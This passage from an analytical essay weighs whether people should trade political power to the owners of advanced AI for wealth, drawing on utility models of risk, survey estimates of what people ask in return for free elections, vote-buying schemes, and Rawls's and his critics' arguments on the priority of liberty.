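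In one version of the same model, the household can buy stakes in AI companies that are closed to most investors today. These stakes protect its share of consumption in good and bad outcomes alike, so it loses that reason for a veto. In the break-even rule, this insurance would raise L, the utility left after a loss, but only if the household can keep its stakes once it has lost power. If blocking AI reduced people's consumption by a fifth, u₀ would fall, and the γ = 2 ceiling on a risk of death would rise from 14.3% to 17.9%.

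### A risk that returns every year

A payer could keep its promise for decades and then break it. Let h be the hazard, the chance in any one year that the transfers stop for good, and let ρ (rho) be the discount rate, the amount by which wellbeing counts for less with each year of delay. A constant hazard works like extra discounting, because later years are less likely to arrive. Growiec and Prettner use this result for extinction in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025). If loss means death and refusal is safe, accepting is worth u₁/(ρ + h) and refusing is worth u₀/ρ. People should accept when

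h ≤ ρ(u₁/u₀ − 1).

With ρ at 2%, unlimited wealth justifies a yearly hazard of at most 0.33%, or about 1 in 300, if γ = 2. With log utility (γ = 1), a hundredfold rise in wealth justifies at most 1.5%. These standards are demanding, since the promise would have to last an average of 300 years in the first case and about 65 in the second.

A transfer can justify a larger risk of loss if the loss would leave people with a utility of L instead of killing them. The largest acceptable hazard is then ρ(u₁ − u₀)/(u₀ − L). If their consumption would fall to half of today's level, this hazard is 2% a year for unlimited wealth at γ = 2 and 13% a year for a hundredfold rise at γ = 1. A promise that lasts 20 years on average, about as long as India paid its princes, has a hazard of 5% a year. A household with log utility (γ = 1) should therefore accept such a promise of a hundredfold rise, but 5% is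 too high at γ = 2 even for unlimited wealth.

The choice of ρ matters as much as the choice of γ. Halving ρ to 1% halves all these figures, because people who care more about the distant future lose more when the payments end. Jones found the same pattern for a one-time risk of extinction. When he reduced discounting so that the future lost 0.55% of its weight each year instead of 2%, the largest acceptable risk for infinite consumption fell from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2. Parents who count their grandchildren's lives as heavily as their own should therefore be much more cautious than someone thinking only about the next 30 years.

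The yearly rule also assumes the full transfer arrives at once. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that the benefits of AI will come slowly, because production depends on many tasks and the tasks machines still do badly hold back the rest. Harm can come sooner, since damage to one essential part can stop the whole process. If people gave up their power immediately but saw no rise in consumption for 20 years, the acceptable hazard for unlimited wealth at γ = 2 would fall from 0.33% to 0.21%. With log utility and a hundredfold rise in consumption, it would fall from 1.5% to 0.9%.

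### One gamble for everybody

In Jones's model, the certain death of a tenth of the population and a 10% chance of extinction are equally bad, because either gives each person a 10% chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view could justify more caution. Growiec and Prettner offer one reason to disagree, which is that survivors can have children and restore the population, whereas extinction is permanent. Individuals might therefore reasonably take risks with their own lives that humanity should not take with everyone's.

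The blogger harsimony (2024) tried to build this caution into the mathematics in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, giving extra people sharply diminishing value cuts the acceptable risk from about 30% to 8%. A milder version, in which the value of population rises with its logarithm, gives 36%. Caution about humanity as a whole can thus matter as much as γ, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

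The exchange concentrates risk in a similar way. If a single payer stopped the transfers, everyone would lose them at once, and no group with power of its own would be left to help. A population that relied on several independent payers might face the same average risk with a much smaller chance of losing everything.

harsimony also warns that a society which accepts very high risks again and again will eventually be ruined. This bears on a population that sells its power in stages. At γ = 2, the break-even rule provides some protection if people apply it consistently. Each enrichment leaves them with more to lose and less to gain, so a series of gambles, each exactly at break-even, never adds up to more than a 14.3% risk of death. If they judged every new offer as though they were still living at today's standard, they could accept a 14.3% risk ten times over and would have only a 21% chance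 of surviving all ten. Log utility has no such limit, because there is always a transfer large enough to justify another gamble.

The break-even risk also varies with how much a person already consumes. At γ = 2, unlimited wealth justifies a 57% risk of death for someone who consumes a quarter of the American average, but only a 1.4% risk for someone who consumes ten times the average. A worldwide decision would therefore expose many well-off people to a risk that only poorer people had reason to accept. Transfers only to the poor would avoid this problem.

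The people who make the decision may also tolerate more risk than the average person. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* reports that Jones has this concern about AI entrepreneurs, and Growiec and Prettner say the same of political leaders and the heads of AI companies. These people might also be the payers in the exchange. They would then receive the power whether or not the transfers continued, so their willingness to go ahead would not show whether the recipients should.

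### Longer life

Medicine is the strongest exception to these low limits on acceptable risk. An AI that could raise growth to 10% might also cure cancer and heart disease. In Jones's model, cutting yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5% raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable risk of extinction then rises from 4.9% to 29.0% at γ = 2 and from 1.9% to 26.5% at γ = 3.

Most of that increase comes from lower mortality rather than higher consumption. In the model, ordinary mortality and discounting together reduce the weight of the future by 2% a year. Halving mortality lowers this to 1.5%, which makes the same yearly utility worth a third more over a lifetime. That alone would justify a risk of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%, even if consumption didn't rise. Another year of the same good life adds as much as the year before it, whereas extra consumption has diminishing returns.

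Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this reasoning much further. He supposes that AI could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching such an AI would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If life also became better, the cut-off would be

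1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after the launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after.

The 97% figure gives a year of life more than 1,300 years from now the same weight as next year. A 3% discount rate, which Bostrom uses in some of his later calculations, lowers the figure to about 44%. The figure also depends on how much life is gained. If medicine raised remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the cut-off without discounting would be 33%. Bostrom accepts that people may value extra years less as their lives get longer, and notes that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Even so, the argument is strong for existing people, especially those who are old or ill. It is weaker for anyone who also cares about later generations, whom Bostrom deliberately leaves out and who would never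 live if the launch went wrong.

Jones and Bostrom each compare a world that has the medical treatments with one that lacks them. Neither shows that people would have to give up power to get the treatments. If people who refused the exchange would get the same treatments, longer life would raise the value of both choices in the same proportion, and the largest one-time risk of death that the exchange could justify at γ = 2 would return to 14.3%.

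Jones himself gives a reason to expect the treatments to spread. In *AI and Economic Growth*, he explains that any number of people can use an idea at once, as billions did with the design of the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. A new drug still needs factories and clinics, but researchers only have to invent it once. A population that kept its votes could fund the research, buy the treatments or make their release a condition of letting AI companies operate. Treatments developed with specialised medical AI, or without AI, would further weaken the case for a transfer. Bostrom notes that the prospect of such breakthroughs could justify delaying superintelligence considerably, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

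Refusing the exchange might still delay the medicine. If it delayed Bostrom's treatments by ten years, about 22% of people would die during the wait at his starting mortality rate. Accepting would then increase average life expectancy only if its risk of death were below about 21%, which is far less than 97% but more than money alone could justify at γ = 2. With a five-year delay, the cut-off would be about 11%. The case for accepting is much stronger than these averages suggest for someone with a terminal illness, and weaker for a healthy 20-year-old.

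Medicine also differs from a yearly payment because a payer cannot take back a completed cure. A population could ask for the cures before handing over any power, which would remove part of the commitment problem. A treatment people needed every month would make that problem worse, since its supplier could threaten their lives as well as their incomes.

### When no transfer is large enough

The exchange is a bad bargain at almost any size if utility has a low ceiling, loss would be nearly as bad as death, and accepting would add more danger than that ceiling can justify. If refusing carries no danger, no transfer is large enough to justify a 20% risk of death at γ = 2, or an 8% risk at γ = 3. If people would also get a good share of AI's wealth and medicine after refusing, no transfer could justify even much smaller risks.

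Diminishing marginal utility alone does not establish the claim. A 46% rise in consumption is enough to justify a 5% risk of death at γ = 2, as is a 65% rise at γ = 3. Anyone who thinks the risk is that small needs another reason to reject the offer, such as Jones's lower cut-offs once ordinary growth is included, the added badness of a loss that affects everyone, or the value of power itself.

Doubt about γ also favours the offer. Suppose a person gives log utility a 10% chance of being correct and γ = 2 a 90% chance, and assigns death the same value under both, and likewise today's life. A hundredfold rise would then justify an 18% risk of death instead of 14.2%. Unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certainty, because even a small chance that utility has no ceiling outweighs everything else once wealth is large enough. Defenders of the claim can restrict it to transfers that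 an economy could pay, where log utility has only a modest effect, but they would need to be certain that utility has a ceiling to extend it to every imaginable sum.

The claim fails for people who could fall back on today's standard of living and for those who would be no safer if they refused. It is weak for someone in deep poverty with no other way out. At γ = 2, such a person living on a quarter of average American consumption could justify a 50% risk of death to reach that average.

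## What people ask for in return for political power

The break-even rule counts power only as protection against loss, but many people also value it for other reasons. Political scientists have tried to measure how much they value it by asking what income would persuade someone to live without free elections. The answer is a willingness to pay, meaning the extra income for which people say they would give up something they value. Laboratory experiments add evidence from choices about real money, though the sums are small and the decisions are private.

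### The price of free elections

*Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023) surveyed 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Every respondent saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, picked the one they preferred in each pair, and rated both from 0 to 10. The societies varied at random in six ways: the respondent's own income, the average income, whether people chose the government through free elections, whether there was public health insurance, how unequal incomes were, and whether effort or personal connections mattered more for getting ahead.

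Because the features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one added to a society's rating. They divided the effect of free elections by the effect of extra income to find the income gain that would raise the rating by the same amount. That gain was 219% of average national income in the United States, 168% in Brazil and 236% in France. In dollars adjusted for local prices, it was $13,165 a month in the United States, $2,141 in Brazil and $9,714 in France. Public health insurance was worth 65% of average income in Brazil and 54% in the United States, but 200% in France, almost as much as elections.

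Some respondents did not value elections at all. The researchers used each person's answers to predict how a whole population would choose between two societies. If the societies differed only in whether they held elections, about a quarter of people would prefer the one without them. In Brazil and France, a majority would prefer the society without elections only if everyone's income were about 400% higher there. In the United States, it would have to be about 500% higher.

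In 2025 the same team ran a larger version in eight countries, with about 2,000 respondents in most of them. The table shows the results from Adserà, Arenas and Boix's *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (2026) as a percentage of each country's average income. One column is based on the ratings and the other on respondents' choices within each pair.

| Country | Price of elections, from ratings | Price of elections, from choices |
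|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 186% | 196% |
| United States | 110% | 125% |
| Mexico | 96% | 104% |
| South Africa | 70% | 96% |
| Philippines | 62% | 78% |
| India (cities) | 61% | 58% |
| Singapore | 49% | 43% |
| China (cities) | 31% | 26% |

The average American asked for about four times as large a share of average income as the average Chinese city-dweller. Most of the gap comes from differences in how much people valued elections, since income mattered to respondents in every country. It is unclear from the figures why Chinese respondents asked for so little. They may care less about choosing a government, doubt that elections would let them choose one, or be wary of praising elections in a survey. People in any country who thought their fellow citizens were not ready for democracy valued elections less.

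People would also give up elections for safety. In most of the eight countries, they put about the same value on the average income as on moving from a neighbourhood where people were frequently afraid to walk alone at night to one where they rarely were. A payer that could also offer safe streets might therefore need to offer less money.

The price also rises with income. Adserà and colleagues compared imaginary societies in which the respondent would have a below-average income with ones in which they would have an above-average income. Free elections made both kinds of society more appealing by about the same amount. But at low incomes people would give up elections for extra income worth roughly 20% to 50% of the national average income (about 75% in Argentina), while at high incomes they wanted 50% to 100%. Extra money mattered less to people at higher incomes, so it took more to make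 up for the same loss.

How much more money richer people ask for depends on the curvature of utility. Suppose a person on the average income would give up elections for a 110% rise in income. If γ is 2, that rise adds 0.52 to the person's utility, so elections must be worth 0.52. Someone who values elections equally but already consumes twice the average could gain at most 0.5 from unlimited wealth, and would refuse every offer. Under log utility, the richer person would ask for twice as much money. Counting the loss of 0.52 in the break-even rule would lower the largest risk of death that unlimited wealth can justify at γ = 2 from 14.3% to 7.4%.

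### What the prices imply for a hundredfold offer

A hundredfold rise in income is an increase of 9,900%, about 40 times the highest price in either study. If the prices still apply to increases that large, the average respondent in every country would accept the offer, and so would a majority in the simulations. This is a serious problem for the claim that people would not sell their political power at any price.

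These prices are least reliable for large sums. In the 2023 study, the respondent's income ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so no respondent considered a tripled income. The estimates for larger sums are based on how people reacted to these small differences, on the assumption that each further dollar would matter as much as the first. The later study offered incomes from about 0.3 to 2.8 times the average, which covers a doubling but falls far short of a hundredfold rise.

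The estimate for the United States fell by half between the two studies, from 219% to 110%. The second study's wider range of incomes may be one reason. When two societies offer similar incomes, people may ignore the difference and choose on other grounds, which overstates how much they value elections. But the researchers also added safety to the list of features, used a different survey company, and ran the second study three years later, so nobody can say how much each change mattered.

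The estimates also depend on how many pairs are counted. When the researchers used only the first pair each person saw, the American price was 181% of average income from ratings and 216% from choices. The abstract of the 2026 study gives the price as twice the average income, which is close to these figures but well above the estimates from all eight pairs.

The simulated majorities are even less reliable, because the 2023 study estimated each person's preferences from only 14 ratings. According to those estimates, about 40% of French respondents would dislike living in a richer country even if they were richer themselves. Some people may feel that way, but much of the 40% is probably noise.

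In the 2026 study, moving from a middling income to a high one added about 0.6 points to a society's rating, and going from 2 to 2.5 times the average income added almost nothing. Free elections added 0.26 points in China, 0.64 in the United States and 1.18 in Argentina. If ratings stayed flat at even higher incomes, no sum would persuade the average Argentine on a middling income to give up elections. An American in the same position would at best be close to indifferent between elections and more money, and a Chinese respondent would give them up for a modest sum.

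Income probably still matters above 2.5 times the average, since happiness surveys show life satisfaction rising well beyond that point. People asked to choose between two comfortable salaries may not have thought carefully about the difference. Their answers can suggest that nearly everyone would accept a hundredfold rise or that many people would refuse any sum, depending on how the curve continues beyond the data. The answers are good evidence that most people value elections, but they don't show how people would respond to an offer of AI-funded wealth in exchange for power.

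The prices also assume that only the respondent's income rises, whereas the offer would make everyone richer. Respondents liked societies with a higher average income, especially outside China, Singapore and the United States. Adding the estimated effects of personal and average income lowers the price of elections from 110% to 68% in the United States and from 186% to 84% in Argentina. This favours the offer, since getting ahead of their neighbours is apparently not the only reason people want money.

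Other features of the surveys make the stated prices lower than what people would ask for in the actual exchange. The surveys presented income as a fact about the imaginary society, so respondents had no reason to ask whether a government without elections would keep paying it. Someone who expected the payments to stop would want more, or would refuse. The description also removed only elections, so people could imagine still having independent courts, trade unions and an army of fellow citizens, all of which can restrain an unelected government. Under the offer, they would lose those too.

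Finally, the choices were hypothetical, so respondents may have found it easier to give up elections than they would in real life. They may also have favored democracy because it seemed the proper thing to do, although the proper answer is less obvious when people choose between societies that differ in several ways than when they are asked directly.

### Giving up power one part at a time

In 2024 another group of political scientists used the same method to put a money value on each of several parts of democracy. They surveyed 1,500 to 2,300 people in each of Britain, Hungary, Israel, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. The imaginary countries differed in income and in whether they had free and fair elections, media that could criticise the government, opposition protests, a government that obeyed court rulings, parliamentary oversight, and a government that always respected the law.

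People in all seven countries valued elections most. The average Swede would give them up for an extra 197% of average income, the average Spaniard for 101%, and the average Briton for 71%. People in Portugal asked for the least, at 60%. People asked for much less to give up other protections. In most of the countries, they would give up the freedom to demonstrate for about 30%. Parliamentary oversight was worth 43% in Spain and 13% in Israel.

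These researchers took their income levels from the 2023 study, so the amounts have the same weakness. They also warn that the amounts depend on which features a survey includes. The ranking is more reliable than the amounts because it was similar in every country.

That ranking is worrying because sometimes it is other parts of political power, rather than elections, that make a payer keep its promise. When Indira Gandhi's government first tried to stop paying India's princes, the Supreme Court blocked it. A population that sold its courts and free press but kept its elections would find it harder to learn that a payment had been cut, or to do anything about it before the next vote. If the government could then rig that vote, the elections might not protect people either.

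People did value the cheaper protections highly as a group. In every country, winning majority support for abolishing all five would take a larger rise in income than winning it for abolishing free elections. In Sweden, the rise would have to be about 500%. The researchers conclude that a leader who removes protections one at a time may meet less resistance than one who removes them all at once.

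Their method does not show that buying the protections separately would be cheaper, because it values the bundle by adding up the values of its parts. A ruler who had to keep paying for every part would save little by buying them one at a time, but could save more by ending payments for earlier concessions once later ones had made people weaker. A ruler could also take credit for economic growth. If incomes were going to rise by 30% anyway, the ruler could present that rise as the reward for giving up the right to protest, and people who did not know what they would have earned otherwise might accept it.

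### Paying real money to keep control

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) tested whether people will sacrifice real earnings for control. Participants could bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would. To account for overconfidence, the researchers separately asked them how likely each person was to answer correctly. Given these beliefs, participants would have earned the most on average by betting on themselves in 56.4% of decisions, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to sacrifice 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

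Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2024) repeated the experiment with a different task and again found that people preferred to rely on their own work. In another experiment, participants paid for control whether they stood to gain or lose money, and they seemed to know that their choices were costing them money. This suggests that many people want control for its own sake and are not just misjudging the odds.

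A more elaborate experiment separates the wish to decide from the wish to get a good result. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2013 working paper, published in *Econometrica* in 2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz put participants in pairs of a principal and an agent. The principal began with the right to choose between two projects and could pass that right to the agent. Whoever chose the project also set an effort level between 0 and 100, which was the percentage chance that the project would succeed. More effort cost the decision-maker more money. The principal might earn more from one project and the agent from the other.

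The principal named the lowest effort by the agent at which she would let the agent decide. If the agent had chosen at least that much effort, the agent's decision counted, and if not, hers did. Her best strategy was to name the effort at which keeping the decision and giving it away were equally attractive to her, so there was no need to know how hard she expected the agent to work.

At that point, keeping the decision and delegating it each gave her a lottery with known chances of known payoffs. Later in the experiment, the researchers showed her the same lotteries without mentioning the game and measured how much guaranteed money each was worth to her. If she had cared only about the payoffs, the two amounts would have been equal. But on average, the lottery from delegating was worth 16.7% more. If keeping the decision gave her a lottery worth $10, she would typically have delegated only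 for a lottery worth at least $11.67.

Most principals placed some value on making the decision themselves, and this held in ten versions of the game with different payoffs. They also gave up more when the stakes were higher, so they were not just spending a fixed sum on the pleasure of choosing.

These data show how people behave better than survey answers do, but they concern a different kind of power. The participants controlled their own decision and saw its result, whereas a voter shares a decision with millions of others. Researchers have since used Bartling's method with teams. Teams that agreed easily valued keeping the decision much less than individuals did, often close to zero, while teams that quarrelled valued it very highly. The wish for control may therefore be strong in a divided country and weak in one where people mostly trust each other to decide.

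The premium of 8% to 17% also gives people little reason to refuse the offer, because it is tiny compared with a hundredfold rise in consumption. Someone who likes making their own decisions might prefer the money, since a household with $4 million a year can choose where to live, whether to work and how to spend the day. The experiments support the view that power has some value for its own sake, but they do not show that this value outweighs great wealth.

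### What one vote is worth to its owner

The survey respondents compared whole societies, so each put a price on elections for everyone. A buyer who wanted to end elections could instead buy votes one at a time, and a single vote is worth far less to its seller than elections for everyone are.

In the 2026 study, the average American income was $6,000 a month, so a price of 110% of income comes to about $79,000 a year. Suppose 100 million voters each value elections at that amount and hold a referendum on abolishing them. A payer offers each voter $100 a year to vote for abolition. If any one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, a voter who sells receives $100 a year for an expected loss of about 8 cents a year. But if all the voters sell, they receive a total of $10 billion a year and lose elections they value at $7.9 trillion a year.

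The payer could spend even less by copying the developer in Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters*. It would promise $80,000 a year to any voter whose yes vote was decisive, and $1 a year to everyone else who voted yes. The table shows how one voter would fare, counting the loss of elections as $79,000.

| How the others vote | This voter votes no | This voter votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Enough vote no to keep elections | $0 | +$1 |
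| The result depends on this voter | $0 | +$1,000 |
| Enough vote yes to abolish elections | −$79,000 | −$78,999 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so everyone votes yes and the payer never owes anyone $80,000. The payer buys the end of elections for $1 a voter, or $100 million a year. Even if voters foresee this, none of them has an individual reason to vote no.

A secret ballot would block the scheme, but it wouldn't protect other kinds of power. For example, a company that wants to replace its workers with AI can offer each of them a bonus for training the system. One worker's refusal would barely delay the project, so each has good reason to take the money. Together they lose the power to strike, without the company ever having to negotiate a price for it with the workforce as a whole.

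Requiring everyone's consent would create the opposite problem, because any voter could block the exchange and so could demand a large part of the payer's gain. A few people holding out for enormous sums might then prevent a bargain that would have benefited everyone. The amount each person asks for can therefore be much too low or much too high, depending on how many others have to agree.

Even a majority vote without bribes has a problem, because people value elections differently. Adserà and colleagues estimated each respondent's price for giving up elections. In the United States the median was 119% of average income, and the middle half of prices lay between 91% and 151%. If the payer offered everyone 120%, about half of Americans would get at least their price and might vote to accept. The quarter whose price was above 151% would then lose their elections too, for much less than they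 thought elections were worth.

### Brennan's case that political liberty is worth little

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Political Liberty: Who Needs It?* (2012) that the rights to vote and to run for office are worth little to most of the people who have them. Someone who is free to choose a job or a religion gets the one they choose, whereas a voter would almost certainly have had the same government after staying at home.

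Defenders of political liberty often reply that the vote protects people from being ignored or mistreated. Brennan doubts that a person's own vote does this, because a citizen who was the only one to lose the vote would be about as safe as before. Another reply is that losing the vote is an insult, because it marks a person as inferior. Brennan answers that the vote is a badge of equal standing only by custom, and that societies could have chosen a different badge.

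This is largely convincing as a claim about one person. It also suggests that people who say they would never sell their vote may be thinking more of what it stands for than of what it does for them.

But the exchange concerns everyone's power at once, so no other voters would be left to protect the citizen in Brennan's example. Adding up what each vote is worth while the others remain also does not give the value of all the votes together. In the referendum, 100 million votes at 8 cents each come to $8 million a year, about a millionth of what the voters would lose together. This is consistent with Brennan's argument, which is about what political liberty is worth to an individual and does not address what a whole population should accept for giving it up.

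The argument does weaken the case for refusing alone. If everyone else has accepted, a household that turns down the money stays poorer and gains no protection, because its one vote cannot restrain the payer. A population that wants to refuse, or to hold out for better terms, therefore needs a way to act together. For example, engineers who maintain an AI company's data centres could agree that none of them will train a replacement until all of them have accepted the terms. The company would then have to pay for their combined power to stop the machines, and that power is worth far more than one engineer's refusal.

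## Whether some power should not be for sale at any price

Under both the break-even rule and the survey prices, a large enough sum might be a fair price for power. The American philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that no sum is a fair price once people are reasonably well off. Like the case for refusing the offer, his argument began from the falling value of extra wealth. Critics attacked this reasoning, and Rawls eventually withdrew it but kept the conclusion.

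### Rawls's argument from growing wealth

Rawls asks what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it. In this imagined choice, which he calls the original position, a "veil of ignorance" hides each person's class, talents, religion and aims from them. Nobody can choose rules to favour themselves, so Rawls treats whatever they would agree on as fair. He expects them to choose two principles. One gives everyone the same basic liberties, including the vote, the right to stand for office, freedom of speech and conscience, and protection from arbitrary arrest. The other allows economic inequality only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the worst-off benefit most.

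The liberty principle comes first in lexical order, the order of words in a dictionary. "Azure" comes before "baby" because a comes before b, whatever the later letters are. Similarly, Davenport (1996) explains in *A Critique of Rawls's Arguments for the Lexical Priority of Liberties* that a later principle counts only after society has fully met the earlier one. If one society had slightly better liberties and another were a million times richer, people in the original position would have to choose the freer one.

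A government may therefore limit a basic liberty only for the sake of basic liberties. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) considers a group whose votes might block policies needed for economic growth. The government could not take away their votes for that reason, and by the same rule it could not disenfranchise people who might slow the building of AI. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes a small version of the exchange, in which a law gives needy people welfare payments but bars them from running for election. Rawls's ordering forbids such a law, however large the payments are.

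Section 82 of the 1971 edition of *A Theory of Justice* explains why anyone would accept such a strict order. As a society grows richer, people satisfy their most urgent needs, so further gains serve less urgent wants. The basic liberties also become easier to use, and people care more about pursuing their spiritual and cultural interests and about having some control over the laws they live under. Wealth therefore loses value relative to liberty, and beyond some point it is irrational to accept less liberty for more money.

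This argument and the case for refusing the offer start from the same point, and both conclude that past some level no payment is enough. They differ on why power matters. The case for refusal holds that people need power to keep receiving the wealth. Rawls comes close to this when he warns that accepting less than equal liberty would weaken people's political position, but he is at least as concerned that it would publicly mark them as inferior. He does not rely on the premise that lost power is hard to regain.

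Equal basic liberties also differ from relative power because everyone can gain them at once, which is partly why Rawls valued them. If self-respect depended on being richer than others, one person's gain would be another's loss, but a society can give all its members equal citizenship.

A population could therefore lose nearly all its relative power, as it would under the offer, and still have every basic liberty in law. Rawls anticipated part of this problem. He distinguished a liberty from its worth, which depends on whether people have the means to use it. He also required the political liberties to have "fair value", so that rich and poor citizens have a similar chance to hold office and influence decisions. Davenport doubts that Rawls's theory does enough to stop inequalities in the worth of liberty from growing.

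Rawls's basic liberties do not include a right to own factories or natural resources, so their priority does not by itself prevent a few people from owning the AI. In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, however, Rawls (1999) criticises welfare states that leave wealth concentrated and then help the people who fall behind. He prefers institutions that spread ownership from the start, because a small group that controls the economy can indirectly control politics.

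### A rising price is still a price

The political philosopher Brian Barry objected in 1973 that as extra wealth becomes less valuable to people, the price at which they would give up liberty rises but stays finite. Taylor (2003), in *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty*, quotes Barry's verdict that giving liberty absolute priority is "outlandishly extreme".

The utility formula shows the difference. Suppose a liberty adds b to a person's utility each year. At γ = 2, someone who consumes c would be equally well off without it if consumption rose to c′, where

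1/c − 1/c′ = b, which gives c′/c = 1/(1 − bc).

As bc approaches 1, the necessary rise in consumption grows without limit. Under log utility, c′/c is e^b at every level of consumption. The table shows the rise needed to make up for losing a major liberty (b = 0.5) or accepting a minor restriction (b = 0.05).

| Present consumption | Major liberty, γ = 1 | Major liberty, γ = 2 | Minor restriction, γ = 2 |
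|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 100% | 5% |
| 4 | 65% | no amount | 25% |
| 10 | 65% | no amount | 100% |
| 100 | 65% | no amount | no amount |

With log utility, the dollar price rises in proportion to wealth but is always finite. With γ = 2, there is a level of wealth beyond which no payment is enough, as Rawls said, but that level is higher for less important liberties. Even a person who consumes 100 times today's average would accept a restriction that lowered their utility by 0.005 if their consumption doubled. Lexical order forbids even that trade. Rawls also claims that people care more about liberty as they grow richer, which makes b larger but not infinite.

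Barry's objection therefore refutes the claim that every basic liberty has absolute priority, but an opponent of the offer does not need that claim. The offer takes away almost all political power at once, and at γ = 2 a well-off person could reasonably refuse to give that up for any sum and still sell some minor right cheaply.

### Hart's two unhappy citizens

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted that people behind the veil would want the priority rule. In a 1973 passage reproduced in Pomona College's *Hart on Rawls on Liberty*, he compares the worst position someone could end up in with and without the rule. Without it, society might give up political liberties to become richer, and the worst-placed person would be someone who longed to use those liberties and didn't care about the money. With it, the worst-placed person would be someone just prosperous enough for the rule to apply,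 who would gladly have given up political liberties for a higher income.

Behind the veil, people do not know how strongly they will want political freedom or more wealth, so Hart thinks they cannot tell which would be worse to go without. Once they knew, their preferences would differ, which fits the wide range of prices that people later put on free elections. Hart allows that religious freedom might be a stronger case, since being forbidden to practise one's faith is plausibly worse than missing a rise in income.

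He suspected that Rawls had reached his answer by relying on an unstated ideal of a public-spirited citizen who counts political activity and service to others among the chief goods of life. Such a citizen would never sell the vote, but someone who cared mainly about family and gardening might.

Hart's comparison supports a sale less strongly when the buyer controls advanced AI. His second unhappy citizen is barely prosperous, whereas a comfortable household would lose much less by missing a hundredfold rise in wealth. He also objected to forbidding even a temporary exchange, but here a temporary exchange would depend on the people in control giving the power back. A society that keeps its liberties can reconsider the offer later, so a mistaken refusal is easier to correct than a mistaken acceptance. This risk is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that liberty always ranks above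 wealth.

### Rawls replaces the argument

Rawls conceded much of this in his Tanner lecture, given in 1981 and published in expanded form in 1982. In its last footnote, he says that he should not have appealed to the diminishing significance of economic gains. On that argument, liberty and wealth are compared on one scale, and liberty outweighs wealth only once further gains matter little enough. He now held that some interests rank above others, so no gain in a lower interest can make up for a loss in a higher one.

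The new argument starts from citizens who cooperate over a whole lifetime on terms that each can accept. To do this they need two capacities, which Rawls calls moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms and act on them. The other is the ability to form, pursue and change an idea of a worthwhile life. The basic liberties are the social conditions for developing and using these powers. People need freedom of conscience, for example, to reconsider a religion they grew up with, and political liberties to judge and influence the laws.

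Rawls agreed with Hart that the theory rested on a liberal idea of the person, but denied that this was the ideal of the active citizen. A keen gardener with no interest in politics has the same two moral powers as a senator, and the law should protect both people's liberties.

Rawls concluded that the basic liberties are inalienable. A contract to give one up would have no legal force, however rational and voluntary it was, and a majority could not vote them away, however strongly it wished to. He described them as "beyond all price" to free and equal citizens, an idea he borrowed from Montesquieu. He knew that some people would still want to sell their liberties. They may promise their vote to a party, for example, but the state will not enforce the promise.

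Under this rule, a household could take the payer's money and vote as before, and a payer who foresaw this would have little reason to buy. The rule would also protect voters from being bought off one by one. But it can stop people from selling their power only while courts enforce it, so it cannot help them once somebody else controls the courts.

The revised edition makes the same change to section 82. Rawls rewrote its first six paragraphs to correct what he calls in the preface "a serious mistake", and he removed the passage on the diminishing significance of wealth. In the new version, people in the original position first secure their interest in being free to form and revise their aims, and only then seek the means to pursue them. Liberty still takes priority only after a society can meet basic needs and make the liberties effective, and Rawls still agrees with John Stuart Mill that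 people's interest in liberty grows stronger as conditions improve. Growing wealth therefore helps explain when liberty takes priority over wealth, but no longer why it does. Citing Rawls for the view that diminishing returns put liberty beyond price relies on an argument he gave up.

### From very important to always first

The political theorist Robert Taylor defends the priority of liberty but finds most of Rawls's arguments for it too weak. Taylor (2003) identifies an "inference fallacy", which is to show that a liberty serves a very important interest and then conclude that it must always come first. Rawls argues, for example, that equal citizenship supports self-respect. This is a strong reason to protect the basic liberties, but it does not rule out every small restriction. In *The Priority of Liberty*, Taylor (2014) gives the example of a ban on Holocaust denial for the sake of political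 stability, which would not make anyone a second-class citizen because it would apply to everyone equally.

The case for refusing the offer can rest on the same mistake. If power protects people's lives and incomes, they should demand a great deal before giving any up. But this does not mean they should never give up a little power for a very large and secure gain.

Some liberties have a stronger claim to absolute protection than others. A believer who expects eternal punishment for abandoning certain rites may be psychologically unable to keep an agreement that lets the state ban those rites. Taylor thinks this supports absolute priority for religious freedom and bodily integrity, but supports it less strongly for freedom of speech, because stable democracies restrict speech to different degrees without provoking revolt.

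Taylor turns to Kant to defend the whole list. On this view, people are free because they can stand back from their desires and decide which to follow, and they should never trade away that ability in order to satisfy a desire. The liberties that the ability depends on therefore have the same rank. This closes the logical gap, but only for people who accept Kant's ranking. Taylor concedes in the 2003 article that the argument does not suit Rawls's later theory, which was meant to be acceptable to citizens with different philosophies and religions.

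The vote is an especially hard case because people can reflect on their lives without it. Taylor imagines letting only a random tenth of the population vote in each election. Politicians would still have to please a fair sample of the public, so everyone's other liberties would be about as safe as before, and the people not chosen would save time. If the vote mattered only because it protects other liberties, people should accept this scheme for a modest saving. Taylor therefore suggests a separate reason to give political liberties priority: people develop and exercise their sense of justice by taking part in self-government.

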